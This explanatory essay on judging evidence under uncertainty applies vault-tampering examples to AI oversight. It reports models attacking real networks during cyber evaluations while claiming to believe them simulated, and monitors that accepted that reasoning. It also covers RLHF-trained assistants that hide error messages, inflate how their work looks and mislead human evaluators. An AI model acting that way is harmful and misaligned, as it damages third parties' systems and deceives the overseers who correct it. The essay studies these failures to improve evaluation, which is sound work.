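The first vault owner, looking at a picture of a diamond, gives tampering a probability of 0.022. If the owner judges the picture by its most likely state, it is worth 1. If the owner averages over the states, it is worth 0.78. If the owner judges it by the worst state that fits, it is worth −9. The same rules give these results in other cases:

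| Case | Probability of tampering | Value if tampered with | Most likely state | Average | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 0.022 | −9 | 1 | 0.78 | −9 |
| Second owner | 0.158 | −9 | 1 | −0.58 | −9 |
| First owner, larger loss | 0.022 | −99 | 1 | −1.17 | −99 |
| Very reliable camera, larger loss | 0.0001 | −99 | 1 | 0.99 | −99 |

Judging by the most likely state gives a value of 1 in every row. This does little harm when one state has nearly all the probability and the others are not much worse, as when someone reads the time from a clock that might have stopped. It misleads when a rare state is very bad, because the calculation leaves out the size of the loss. The result also depends on how finely the owner divides the states. If tampering has a probability of 0.6, split equally among nine methods, each method has a probability of about 0.07. The safe diamond, at 0.4,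 is then the most likely single state, so this approach gives the picture a value of 1, even though the average is −5.

Judging by the worst state has the opposite fault, because it ignores probability. A camera that misleads its owner once in 10,000 pictures gets the same −99 as one that misleads its owner every other day. Adding a worse state, however far-fetched, lowers the value of every picture that fits it. The rule still makes sense in some situations, such as treating every gun as loaded, where the precaution takes almost no effort and a mistake can be fatal.

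The average takes account of both probability and loss. For an insurer with 10,000 such pictures, they will be worth about 0.78 each on average, provided the 0.022 is right. A single owner will get either 1 or −9, but averaging is still reasonable if the −9 already reflects how badly the loss would hurt. A more serious problem is that the average needs an accurate probability for rare states, which people know least about. In the third row, changing the probability of tampering from 0.022 (1 in 46) to 0.005 (1 in 200) raises the value from −1.17 to 0.50, and few people could say which of those probabilities they believe.

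### Where the value changes sign

The owner may not need to know the probability that precisely. Let t be the probability of tampering given the picture, and let K be the size of the loss, so that a vault with a tampered camera is worth −K. Then

V̂ = (1 − t) × 1 + t × (−K) = 1 − t(1 + K)

The value falls in a straight line as t rises. An increase of 0.01 in t lowers it by 0.1 if K is 9, and by 1 if K is 99. It reaches zero at

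t = 1 / (1 + K)

which is 0.1 for K = 9 and 0.01 for K = 99. In terms of odds, the picture is good news if the odds that the diamond is safe are better than K to 1. The first owner's odds are 45 to 1, so the picture has a positive value for any loss smaller than 45.

So the owner only has to decide whether t is above or below the threshold. For K = 9 the threshold is 0.1, so the first owner's estimate of 0.022 would have to be more than four times too low to change the verdict. This owner began with a probability of 0.10 that the diamond was gone, so t would reach 0.1 only if a tampered camera concealed every theft. That seems unlikely for ordinary burglars, so the positive verdict looks fairly safe. For K = 99 the verdict is negative, and it would reverse only if tampering accounted for fewer than one picture in 100.

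The owner may be unsure about K as well. If losses of 9 and 99 are equally likely, the average loss is 54 and the picture is worth 1 − 0.022 × 55, or about −0.20. The larger loss accounts for most of that average, so finding out how bad a theft would be may be more useful than refining the estimate of t.

Zero is the right threshold only if the alternative is worth zero. Suppose the owner could instead move whatever is in the vault to a bank and get a guaranteed value of 0.5. Leaving it in the vault would then be better only if 1 − t(1 + K) > 0.5, which for K = 9 means t < 0.05.

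With several bad states, each has its own probability tᵢ and loss Kᵢ, and the value is

V̂ = 1 − Σ tᵢ(1 + Kᵢ)

Tampering subtracts 0.22 from the first owner's value. A second bad state with a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 999 would subtract 1, lowering the total from 0.78 to −0.22. If the owner considered only states with a probability of at least 1%, they would leave out the one that makes the total negative.

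### Replacing one prior with a set

The threshold is easy to use when a single number is in doubt. When there are many states, an owner can instead choose a set of priors, calculate the value under each, and report the lowest and highest results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews several ways to build the set.

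One way is to suppose that the prior deserves 95% of the weight and that the other 5% could go to any distribution at all. If the owner mixes the 5% into the conditional prior, the value is

0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × (anything from −9 to 1)

which ranges from 0.29 to 0.79. The range extends much further down than up because the picture was already close to the best possible value. The first owner's verdict stays positive, and turns negative only if the share of other distributions can exceed 8%. For the second owner the range is −1.00 to −0.50. The two ranges do not overlap, so the owners disagree by more than either of them would put down to a 5% doubt.

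The minimum depends on whether the owner mixes in the 5% before or after conditioning on the picture. Mixing it in before, when the prior still includes an empty pedestal, lowers the first owner's minimum only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25. But suppose a third owner expected to see an empty pedestal, and gave a safe diamond a prior probability of 0.09, tampering 0.002 and visible theft 0.908. The odds between a safe diamond and tampering are again 45 to 1, and the value given the picture is again 0.78. But an extra 5% on tampering is large compared with 0.09, and the minimum drops to −2.78. Small errors in the prior can therefore change the value much more when the owner expects bad news and gets good news.

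Giacomini and Kitagawa go much further and allow every distribution on the preimage. They keep a single prior over the groups of states that the data can distinguish, and let the probabilities within each group be anything. To find the lowest possible average, they take the worst value in each group and weight it by the group's posterior probability. They use the best values to find the highest. After a clear picture of a diamond, only one group is left, so the probability that the diamond is safe can be anything from 0 to 1, and the average ranges from −9 to 1.

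This range accurately reflects what the picture establishes, but it gives the owner little help with a decision. Giacomini and Kitagawa do not consider wide ranges a defect of the method, because a wide range may encourage a researcher to look for other evidence. The weight sensor under the pedestal would provide such evidence. With 5% of any distribution mixed in, a normal reading narrows the first owner's range from 0.29–0.79 to 0.96–0.99.

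Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, look for something between one prior and all of them. They point out that a researcher often has a partly credible prior, and may find it absurd to include a prior that puts all its weight on one extreme state. Their set contains every conditional prior whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from a benchmark is at most λ. With the first owner's conditional prior as the benchmark, the results are:

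| λ | Range for the probability of tampering | Range for the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.045 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.113 | −0.13 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.437 | −3.37 to 1 |
| 3.83 or more | 0 to 1 | −9 to 1 |

The value can reach zero once λ is about 0.078. Because nobody has intuitions about λ, Giacomini and colleagues recommend asking people for a plausible range for a quantity they know about, then choosing the λ that matches it. An owner who thought the probability of tampering might be as high as 5% would choose a λ of about 0.014. This is a roundabout way of stating a range for t when there are only two states, but it is more useful with thousands, because one judgment about a familiar quantity limits all the others.

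However, the method cannot account for a state whose benchmark probability is zero, because the divergence is infinite for any prior that gives that state weight. If the owner never thought of a replica on the pedestal, no λ, however large, will include that possibility. Mixing in 5% of any distribution does cover such a state, provided the state is no worse than the worst one the owner allowed for.

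### How much of a conclusion came from the prior

Comparing the answer from one prior with the range from a set also shows how much the prior contributed. Giacomini and Kitagawa measure this as

1 − (width of the interval under a single prior) / (width of the interval under all conditional priors)

A result of 0 means that choosing a particular conditional prior did not narrow the interval. A result close to 1 means that nearly all of the apparent precision came from that choice.

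Giacomini and colleagues applied this to a published model of US monetary policy, using monthly data from 1965 to 2007. The model's assumptions concern how the central bank reacts to the economy. One is that it does not cut interest rates when output or prices rise. With the usual single prior, the probability that output falls after an unexpected rise in interest rates was about 85%, both immediately and a year later. When they allowed every conditional prior that fits the assumptions, the lowest probability was close to zero at every date. On average, the 95% interval for output under the single prior was 60% narrower than the interval that holds for all these priors.

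With λ at 0.1, every prior in the set gave an average fall in output at all dates. With λ at 1, this was true only at some dates within the first year, and with λ at 10 it was true at none. People can therefore conclude that output falls only if they think the usual prior is roughly right.

Giacomini and colleagues also combined the model with a stricter one, whose assumptions leave only one possible answer and imply that output falls. With equal weight on the two, the lowest probability of a fall after a year was 50%. The average effect after a year is negative under every prior only if the stricter model has a weight of at least 0.55. Readers can compare this threshold with their own confidence in the stricter assumptions.

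Read and Zhu (2026), in *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, studied a model of the oil market with many more assumptions, including some about what moved the market in particular historical episodes. The model's conclusions were broadly the same whichever conditional prior they used. Such checks are hard to run because so few states satisfy all the assumptions. In one earlier model, only 16 of 5 million randomly drawn candidates did. If a search finds only a few of the states that fit, the range will look narrower than it is. Read and Zhu developed a faster search that starts by penalising candidates that violate the assumptions instead of rejecting them outright, and they drew enough candidates to make this error unlikely.

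The oil model's answer also depends on its assumptions, not just on the data. Each assumption gives some states a probability of zero, so it is also a very firm prior. A vault owner could get an equally stable answer by assuming that nobody can tamper with the camera. The oil market assumptions are better than that one because economists can argue about them one at a time and check some against historical records.

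### Judging by the worst prior

After calculating a range, the owner can base the decision on its lower end. Economists often defend this with an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this, because at least one colour must have a probability of 50% or more in the second urn. But someone who considers every possible mixture and judges each bet by its worst case will value a bet on the first urn at 0.5 and either bet on the second at 0.

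In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this into a general theory. They set out conditions on a person's preferences under which that person acts as if holding a set of priors and choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. One condition is a liking for hedges when probabilities are unknown, which many people would accept on reflection. The theory suits a vault owner who cannot justify a single probability of tampering. The reported figure is the lowest expected value in the set, so if the first owner reports 0.29, anyone whose prior is in the set will agree that the picture is worth at least that much.

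The guarantee is of little use if the set contains every distribution on the preimage. The worst prior then puts all its weight on the worst state, so every picture of a diamond that a tampered camera could have produced gets −9. A vault with ten guards scores the same as one whose camera hangs loose from the wall. Someone with 100 vaults and one investigator couldn't use these scores to decide which vault to investigate, and an AI system trained on them wouldn't learn which good-looking pictures people should trust.

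Following the rule can also lose more value than it saves. In the earlier example, an investigation subtracts 0.5 and reduces the loss from tampering from 9 to 4. In the worst state, the value is −4.5 with an investigation and −9 without one, so the owner would investigate every time. If the 0.022 probability of tampering is right, 1,000 investigations would subtract 500 and recover about 109.

A smaller set avoids giving every picture the same score. With a share ε of any distribution mixed into the conditional prior, the lowest value is

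(1 − ε)V̂ − εK

Pictures with the same worst state now rank in the same order as under the average, and only the threshold for a positive result is stricter. For K = 9 and ε = 0.05, t must be below 0.053, about half the earlier threshold of 0.1.

When the possible loss is very large, even this rule can leave no picture acceptable. If t is zero, so that V̂ is 1, the lowest value is 1 − ε(1 + K), which is positive only if ε is below 1 / (1 + K). The threshold for tampering therefore also applies to doubt about the prior. With K = 99, an owner who gives more than 1% weight to unknown distributions will reject every picture, however reliable the camera seems. This seems to be the strongest reason not to use the rule automatically when the stakes are extreme, because almost nobody can honestly claim to be 99% sure of a prior over states that no sensor can separate.

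Judging by the worst prior can also lead people to contradict themselves. Suppose half the pictures are taken by day and half by night. The owner is sure that 6% of all the pictures are fake, but has no idea how the fakes divide between day and night. Before the owner looks, the value is 1 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.4 under every prior in the set. If a daytime picture arrives, the worst prior puts all the fakes in the daytime, where they make up 12% of the pictures, and the value falls to 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.2. The same happens with a night picture, because the worst prior then puts all the fakes at night. The owner is therefore content before looking and alarmed afterwards whichever picture arrives, even though the fakes cannot all be in the daytime and also all at night.

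*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) proves when this kind of contradiction can be ruled out. The owner must fix one set of probabilities for the groups of states that the data can separate, then choose the range of conditional priors for each group independently. Allowing every distribution on each preimage meets this condition. So does mixing 5% into each conditional prior, or keeping each one close to a benchmark. Keeping the whole prior close to a benchmark generally doesn't, because the probabilities of the groups can then also vary.

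The day-and-night owner could meet the condition by letting the share of fakes range from 0 to 12% separately for day and night. The lowest value before looking would then be −0.2, the same as after looking, so no picture would lower it. But the owner would have to give up the knowledge that the overall share is 6%. Lim argues that a person who wants to keep such knowledge should choose a plan before looking, by comparing how each plan does under its worst prior, and then stick to it. Lim also proves that when the condition holds, a more informative observation is never worth less than a less informative one. The original day-and-night owner, who does not meet the condition, has a reason to avoid looking at the camera.

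### Is the target real or simulated?

AI systems sometimes face a decision like the vault owner's. Developers test how well a system can attack computer networks by having it attack simulated ones, and a simulated company can look much like a real one. Let r be the system's probability that its target is real. If completing a simulated exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real target is worth −K, continuing is worth 1 − r(1 + K). The system should stop once r exceeds 1 / (1 + K).

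Being fairly sure that the target is simulated is therefore not enough to justify continuing. With K = 99, a system that is 95% confident should value continuing at −4. Suppose one exercise in 10,000 has an accidental connection to the internet, and the system sees signs that are 1,000 times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. It should then put r at about 0.09, which means the target is still probably simulated, but continuing is worth about −8. If K were 9, continuing would be barely acceptable, so the decision depends at least as much on how the system weighs harm as on what it believes.

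In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had described three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone.

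Researchers had by then rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, in some cases after changing the evidence. The three incidents they studied in depth turned out differently:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the original run and the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | Clearer signs of reality made little difference to its conduct. Unambiguous evidence stopped it. |
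| An internal research model | It was in a replica of the whole internet, until it realised it was not | It stopped when it realised this, but continued in most of the reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company, which the model assumed was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it continue much less often |

The formula helps interpret the result for Mythos 5. If a system weighs harm against success in this way, we can calculate its K from the r at which it stops. A system that continues until r reaches 0.9 is acting as if K were 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.11, which gives harming a real target only a ninth of the weight of success. Anthropic did not measure the r at which Mythos 5 stopped. But a system that gave real harm much weight should have stopped well before the evidence was unambiguous, unless its belief in the simulation barely changed.

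Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5's belief was biased. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model and the evidence were the same, so the difference must have come from the context, in which Mythos 5 was already pursuing the task. Other evidence suggests that its belief mattered little. Several times, it responded to signs that the system was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was. The researchers also examined its internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

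The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which testers deliberately gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and called the evidence mixed, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examines why the model attacked.

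In Anthropic's reruns, clearer signs of reality had only a small effect on Mythos 5. This does not by itself rule out a mistaken belief in a simulation as the cause of its conduct, because the signs should not have changed r if the model thought them just as likely in a simulation. But the same signs made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, and it still went on attacking, so the belief is unlikely to have been the main cause. It probably had some effect, since unambiguous evidence did stop the model in Anthropic's experiments. Such a belief cannot have been the cause for Opus 4.7, which already thought the company was real and was wrong about whether it had permission.

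Making a system better at recognising reality would therefore help only if the system also gives enough weight to real harm. It is hard to test whether a system does. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They could behave better or worse on a real network, unless they could not have told the simulation from a real one.

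A mistaken r can also spread from the system to whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A monitor that formed its own estimate of r and used the threshold for K = 99 would have raised the alarm even if it had put the probability of a simulation at 95%.

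## When the agent being judged decides which state occurs

The vault owners' probabilities of tampering were for burglars, who do not choose their methods to suit an owner's expectations. The SmartVault's AI system in effect does choose its plan to suit those expectations, and the plan determines which state produces the picture. A prior that was accurate for burglars, or for the same system on an easier job, can therefore be badly wrong for the plan the system carries out.

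### A harder task with the same picture

Suppose the system draws plans at random and carries out the first one whose predicted footage shows a diamond. On an ordinary night, half of all plans keep the diamond safe, one in 200 tampers with the camera, and the rest end with a visibly empty pedestal. So about 1% (0.005/0.505) of the plans that pass tamper with the camera. An owner who opens enough vaults to confirm this will correctly value a picture of a diamond at 0.99 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.90.

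Then the burglars improve, and only one plan in 200 keeps the diamond safe. Tampering is as rare among all plans as it was before, but it now lies behind half of the plans that pass, and their average value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4. The picture has not changed, so an owner with fixed beliefs still values it at 0.90. In general, if a share h of plans reaches a good picture honestly and a share q reaches one by tampering, the probability of tampering given a good picture is q / (h + q). With q fixed at 0.005:

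| Share of plans that succeed honestly | Tampering, given a good picture | True average value | Value reported by an owner with fixed beliefs | Plans tried, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.045 | 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 50% | −4 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0 | 100% | −9 | 0.90 | 200 |

The owner could detect the change by counting how many plans the system rejects, since a long search suggests that honest plans have become scarce. But a trained neural network does much of its searching during training, and may afterwards produce the tampering plan on its first attempt.

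Training can also make a prior inaccurate when the task stays easy. Suppose an agent works honestly in 99% of attempts and gets a good picture in 90% of those. It tampers in the other 1% and gets a good picture in 99% of those. An audit now would find tampering behind 1.1% of the good pictures. Suppose each round of training then makes the agent use each method in proportion to the number of good pictures it produced in the previous round. The odds of tampering grow by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, every round. They are even after about 48 rounds and about 139 to 1 after 100, so the audit's figure, though accurate when measured, no longer describes the agent.

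### What training learns from people's judgments

Lang and colleagues analyse this problem for RLHF. In their model, s is a whole run of the agent and G(s) is its return. The *observation return* is the inferred value of the whole run, given O(s) and the evaluator's belief B:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

When the evaluator compares two runs, the probability of choosing one over the other depends on the difference between their observation returns. With enough comparisons, a program can infer these differences from the probabilities and so recover G_obs up to a constant. But standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats the result as G. Let J(π) be the average of G over the runs of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Training therefore optimizes the policy for a high J_obs, although people want one with a high J.

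Lang and colleagues divide the evaluator's mistakes by direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

An owner who values every picture of a diamond at 0.90 undervalues the situation by 0.10 when the diamond is safe and overvalues it by 9.90 when someone has tampered with the camera.

They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. *Deceptive inflation* means the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so it looks better while people overrate it more. *Overjustification* means the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, so it gives up too much true value to make its merits clearer. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor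 and spends all of it proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

### Why a worse policy needs a favourable error

Let π* be a policy with the highest true value J, and let π_obs be the policy that training selects because it has the highest J_obs. Write Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for the evaluator's average error about a policy. Then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

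because training chose π_obs for its J_obs, so the first bracket cannot be negative. A policy that is truly worse by 5 can therefore win only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least 5 more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the result in this form.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 4.5, takes one more step. The average error Δ is the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. If Δ is higher for π_obs than for π*, then either the overestimation error has gone up or the underestimation error has gone down, or both. Since π_obs also has a higher J_obs and a lower J, the first change amounts to deceptive inflation and the second to overjustification. So whenever training picks a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also maximise J_obs,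 the chosen policy shows at least one of the two. (The last lines of the printed proof have the inequality between the true values the wrong way round.)

The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator's beliefs do not depend on which policy is in use. Training does not have to find the optimum, because the same argument applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse.

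The theorem also doesn't require the agent to intend anything. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a run may begin in a bad state through no fault of the agent, and training favours a policy that gives up some value to hide that state. An overrated policy can still be the best one available, but overestimation does damage when it is larger for a worse policy.

### How suspicious to be of a silent log

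Lang and colleagues apply the definitions to the software assistant that can hide its error messages. The assistant has installed graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Stopping after the drivers gives a return of 1, a successful CUDA installation gives 11, and a failed one gives −4. If the assistant hides a failure, the return is −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the hiding.

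Let p_hide be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, and not to stopping early, when the log mentions only the drivers. The evaluator then values this silent log at

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r)

A visible failure gets −4, so hiding errors scores better than showing them whenever

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs is below it, though that estimate does not seem naive. This evaluator values a silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Once the assistant has learned to try every installation and hide every failure, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, and the estimate of one half is wrong.

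Greater suspicion fixes this if the installation is likely enough to succeed. If the chance of success is below one in three, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes stopping score highest. An attempt with hidden errors always scores higher, because it leaves the same silent log as stopping when it fails and a log showing success when it succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The evaluator values the silent log from stopping at −4.4, while an attempt with visible errors scores 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average. Training favours this attempt, even though it will probably fail, because leaving errors visible shows that the assistant is not hiding a failure.

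In their other example, silence can be good news. The assistant has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a silent log could mean a quiet success or no attempt. A verbose setting proves that the installation worked, but it produces a long log that costs the user r. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 more and a failure 1 less. Let p be the chance of success and p_default the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success after seeing a silent log. Doing nothing then scores 5 × p_default, and the verbose installation scores p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Doing nothing wins if

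p_default > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

and the verbose installation wins if p_default is lower. The quiet installation never wins. When it succeeds, its log looks the same as doing nothing, and when it fails, the log shows an error.

Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, with r = 1, and got the results that the formulas predict:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Policy that training selects | Truly best policy | Average value lost |
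|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, and hide errors | Try, and show errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, and show errors | Stop after the drivers | 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Do nothing | Install quietly | 2 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with a long log | Install quietly | 0.5 |

Learning programs that take account of the evaluator's beliefs can avoid some of these losses. But the evaluator cannot always fix the training by changing the feedback, as another of Lang and colleagues' examples proves. In a vault version of the example, a thief has taken the diamond, and the system can leave the pedestal empty, put a replica on it, or try to recover the real diamond, which works 99 times in 100 and otherwise leaves the pedestal empty. If the feedback favours pictures of a diamond, the replica scores highest because it produces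 one every time, and if it favours pictures of an empty pedestal, leaving the pedestal empty scores highest. Trying to recover the diamond never scores higher than both other plans, whatever prior the owner uses to score the two pictures.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The evaluators in these examples go wrong because their beliefs stay fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy and how the environment works can instead form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes with what the person sees. *Calibrated* means, for example, that about 90% of the claims to which the person gives a 90% probability are true. If the assistant changes its policy after every round, the person also needs to know the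 rule it uses to change it.

An owner who knows that honest plans have become as rare as tampering will value a picture of a diamond at −4, which is correct on average. Interference makes the owner less certain without making the owner's probabilities wrong, so Emmons and colleagues don't call it deception.

Lang and colleagues similarly show that if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons correctly, J_obs equals J, so training optimizes the right objective. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that an assistant always tries and hides its failures will value its silent logs at −5, worse than the −4 for a visible failure. If the assistant always stops after installing the drivers, the evaluator will value a silent log at 1. The assistant then no longer gains by hiding errors or making a pointless attempt. But the evaluator has to value identical logs differently depending on which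 policy produced them, which a reward model that sees only the log can't do.

Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and nobody can determine a large neural network's policy from its weights. Emmons and colleagues show that a prior over policies is enough if that prior is calibrated. Suppose nine in ten vault systems never tamper, one in ten always does, and tampering always produces a good picture. On an easy job, where honest systems succeed 95% of the time, a good picture comes from a tampering system with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 10%. On a hard job, where honest systems succeed 5% of the time, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, and the picture is worth −5.9. A surprisingly good result should therefore make an owner more suspicious of the system that produced it.

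People use their beliefs about the agent when they judge it, but those beliefs may be wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone may favour a path that would be best for a perfect agent, but the trained agent will make mistakes along it. The wrong belief then leads to a worse policy, even though the person saw both paths clearly.

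Interference is also weak evidence that an assistant has bad aims. Emmons and colleagues count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and given the person more information. They prove that an assistant with the same goals as the person may still need to interfere. It might do so to signal something only it knows, or to learn what the person wants from their choices. If the person makes more mistakes when given all the details, it might also leave some out to make the decision easier.

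### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

An agent can influence decisions even when beliefs are calibrated. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. After a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty.

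The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though only 30% are guilty.

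Every belief the judge holds is correct. The probability of guilt is 50% after a result that points to guilt and zero after any other result, and the average, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, is still 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the prior. The judge convicts all the guilty, who are 30% of defendants, and acquits four in seven of the innocent, who are another 40%. So 70% of the verdicts are correct, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation.

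An AI system with a known, fixed policy can influence a vault owner in the same way. Suppose the diamond is safe in 30% of cases, and the owner accepts a picture if its inferred value is at least zero. With a loss of K, the owner tolerates a probability of tampering of up to 1/(1 + K). The system can then show a diamond whenever it is safe and also in some cases where it is gone, until the owner accepts a share of

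0.3 × (1 + K) / K

of all cases. For K = 1 this is 60%, the same as the prosecutor's result. For K = 9 it is 33%, and for K = 99 it is 30.3%. High stakes leave little room for persuasion, because the owner rejects the picture as soon as fakes become more than slightly common.

The prosecutor benefits because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the believed probability of guilt reaches 50%. If the judge's response were proportional to that probability, the average response would depend only on the average belief, which the prosecutor cannot change. This suggests using the inferred value as an AI system's reward instead of a pass or a fail. If the evaluator's beliefs were calibrated, the system would then have no reason to shape the evidence, though it could still increase its reward by making the diamond safe more often.

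That protection can fail if the two sides have different priors. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects.

| | Benefit 1 | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
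| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The politician thinks the bureaucrat is already too optimistic, so ordering a full test of the project would be a mistake. But the politician can order a test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. The bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't, because the bureaucrat then thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. The politician gives a benefit other than 1.5 a probability of 0.90 and so expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it 0.60 and expects the average to stay at 1.7.

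Disagreement changes how likely the sender thinks each outcome is, but Alonso and Câmara prove that it does not let the sender produce any new pattern of beliefs in the receiver. When there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action equals an expected value, as it does here, the sender can benefit under almost every pair of priors. An AI system that has a better idea than its evaluator of which states are common would be in the politician's position, since it could favour checks that it thinks are more likely to give reassuring results than the evaluator thinks they are.

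The agent may know less about the evaluator than these examples assume. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor knows only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants, not how many are guilty. If the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the guilty share could be as low as 20%, if half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, or as high as 70%, if all of the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were. An AI system in training is in a similar position if it learns from approvals alone, but it does not need to know the evaluator's prior, because training can find what wins approval by trial and error.

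### Experiments on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at judging a language model's work in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before and after training on each task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

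| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

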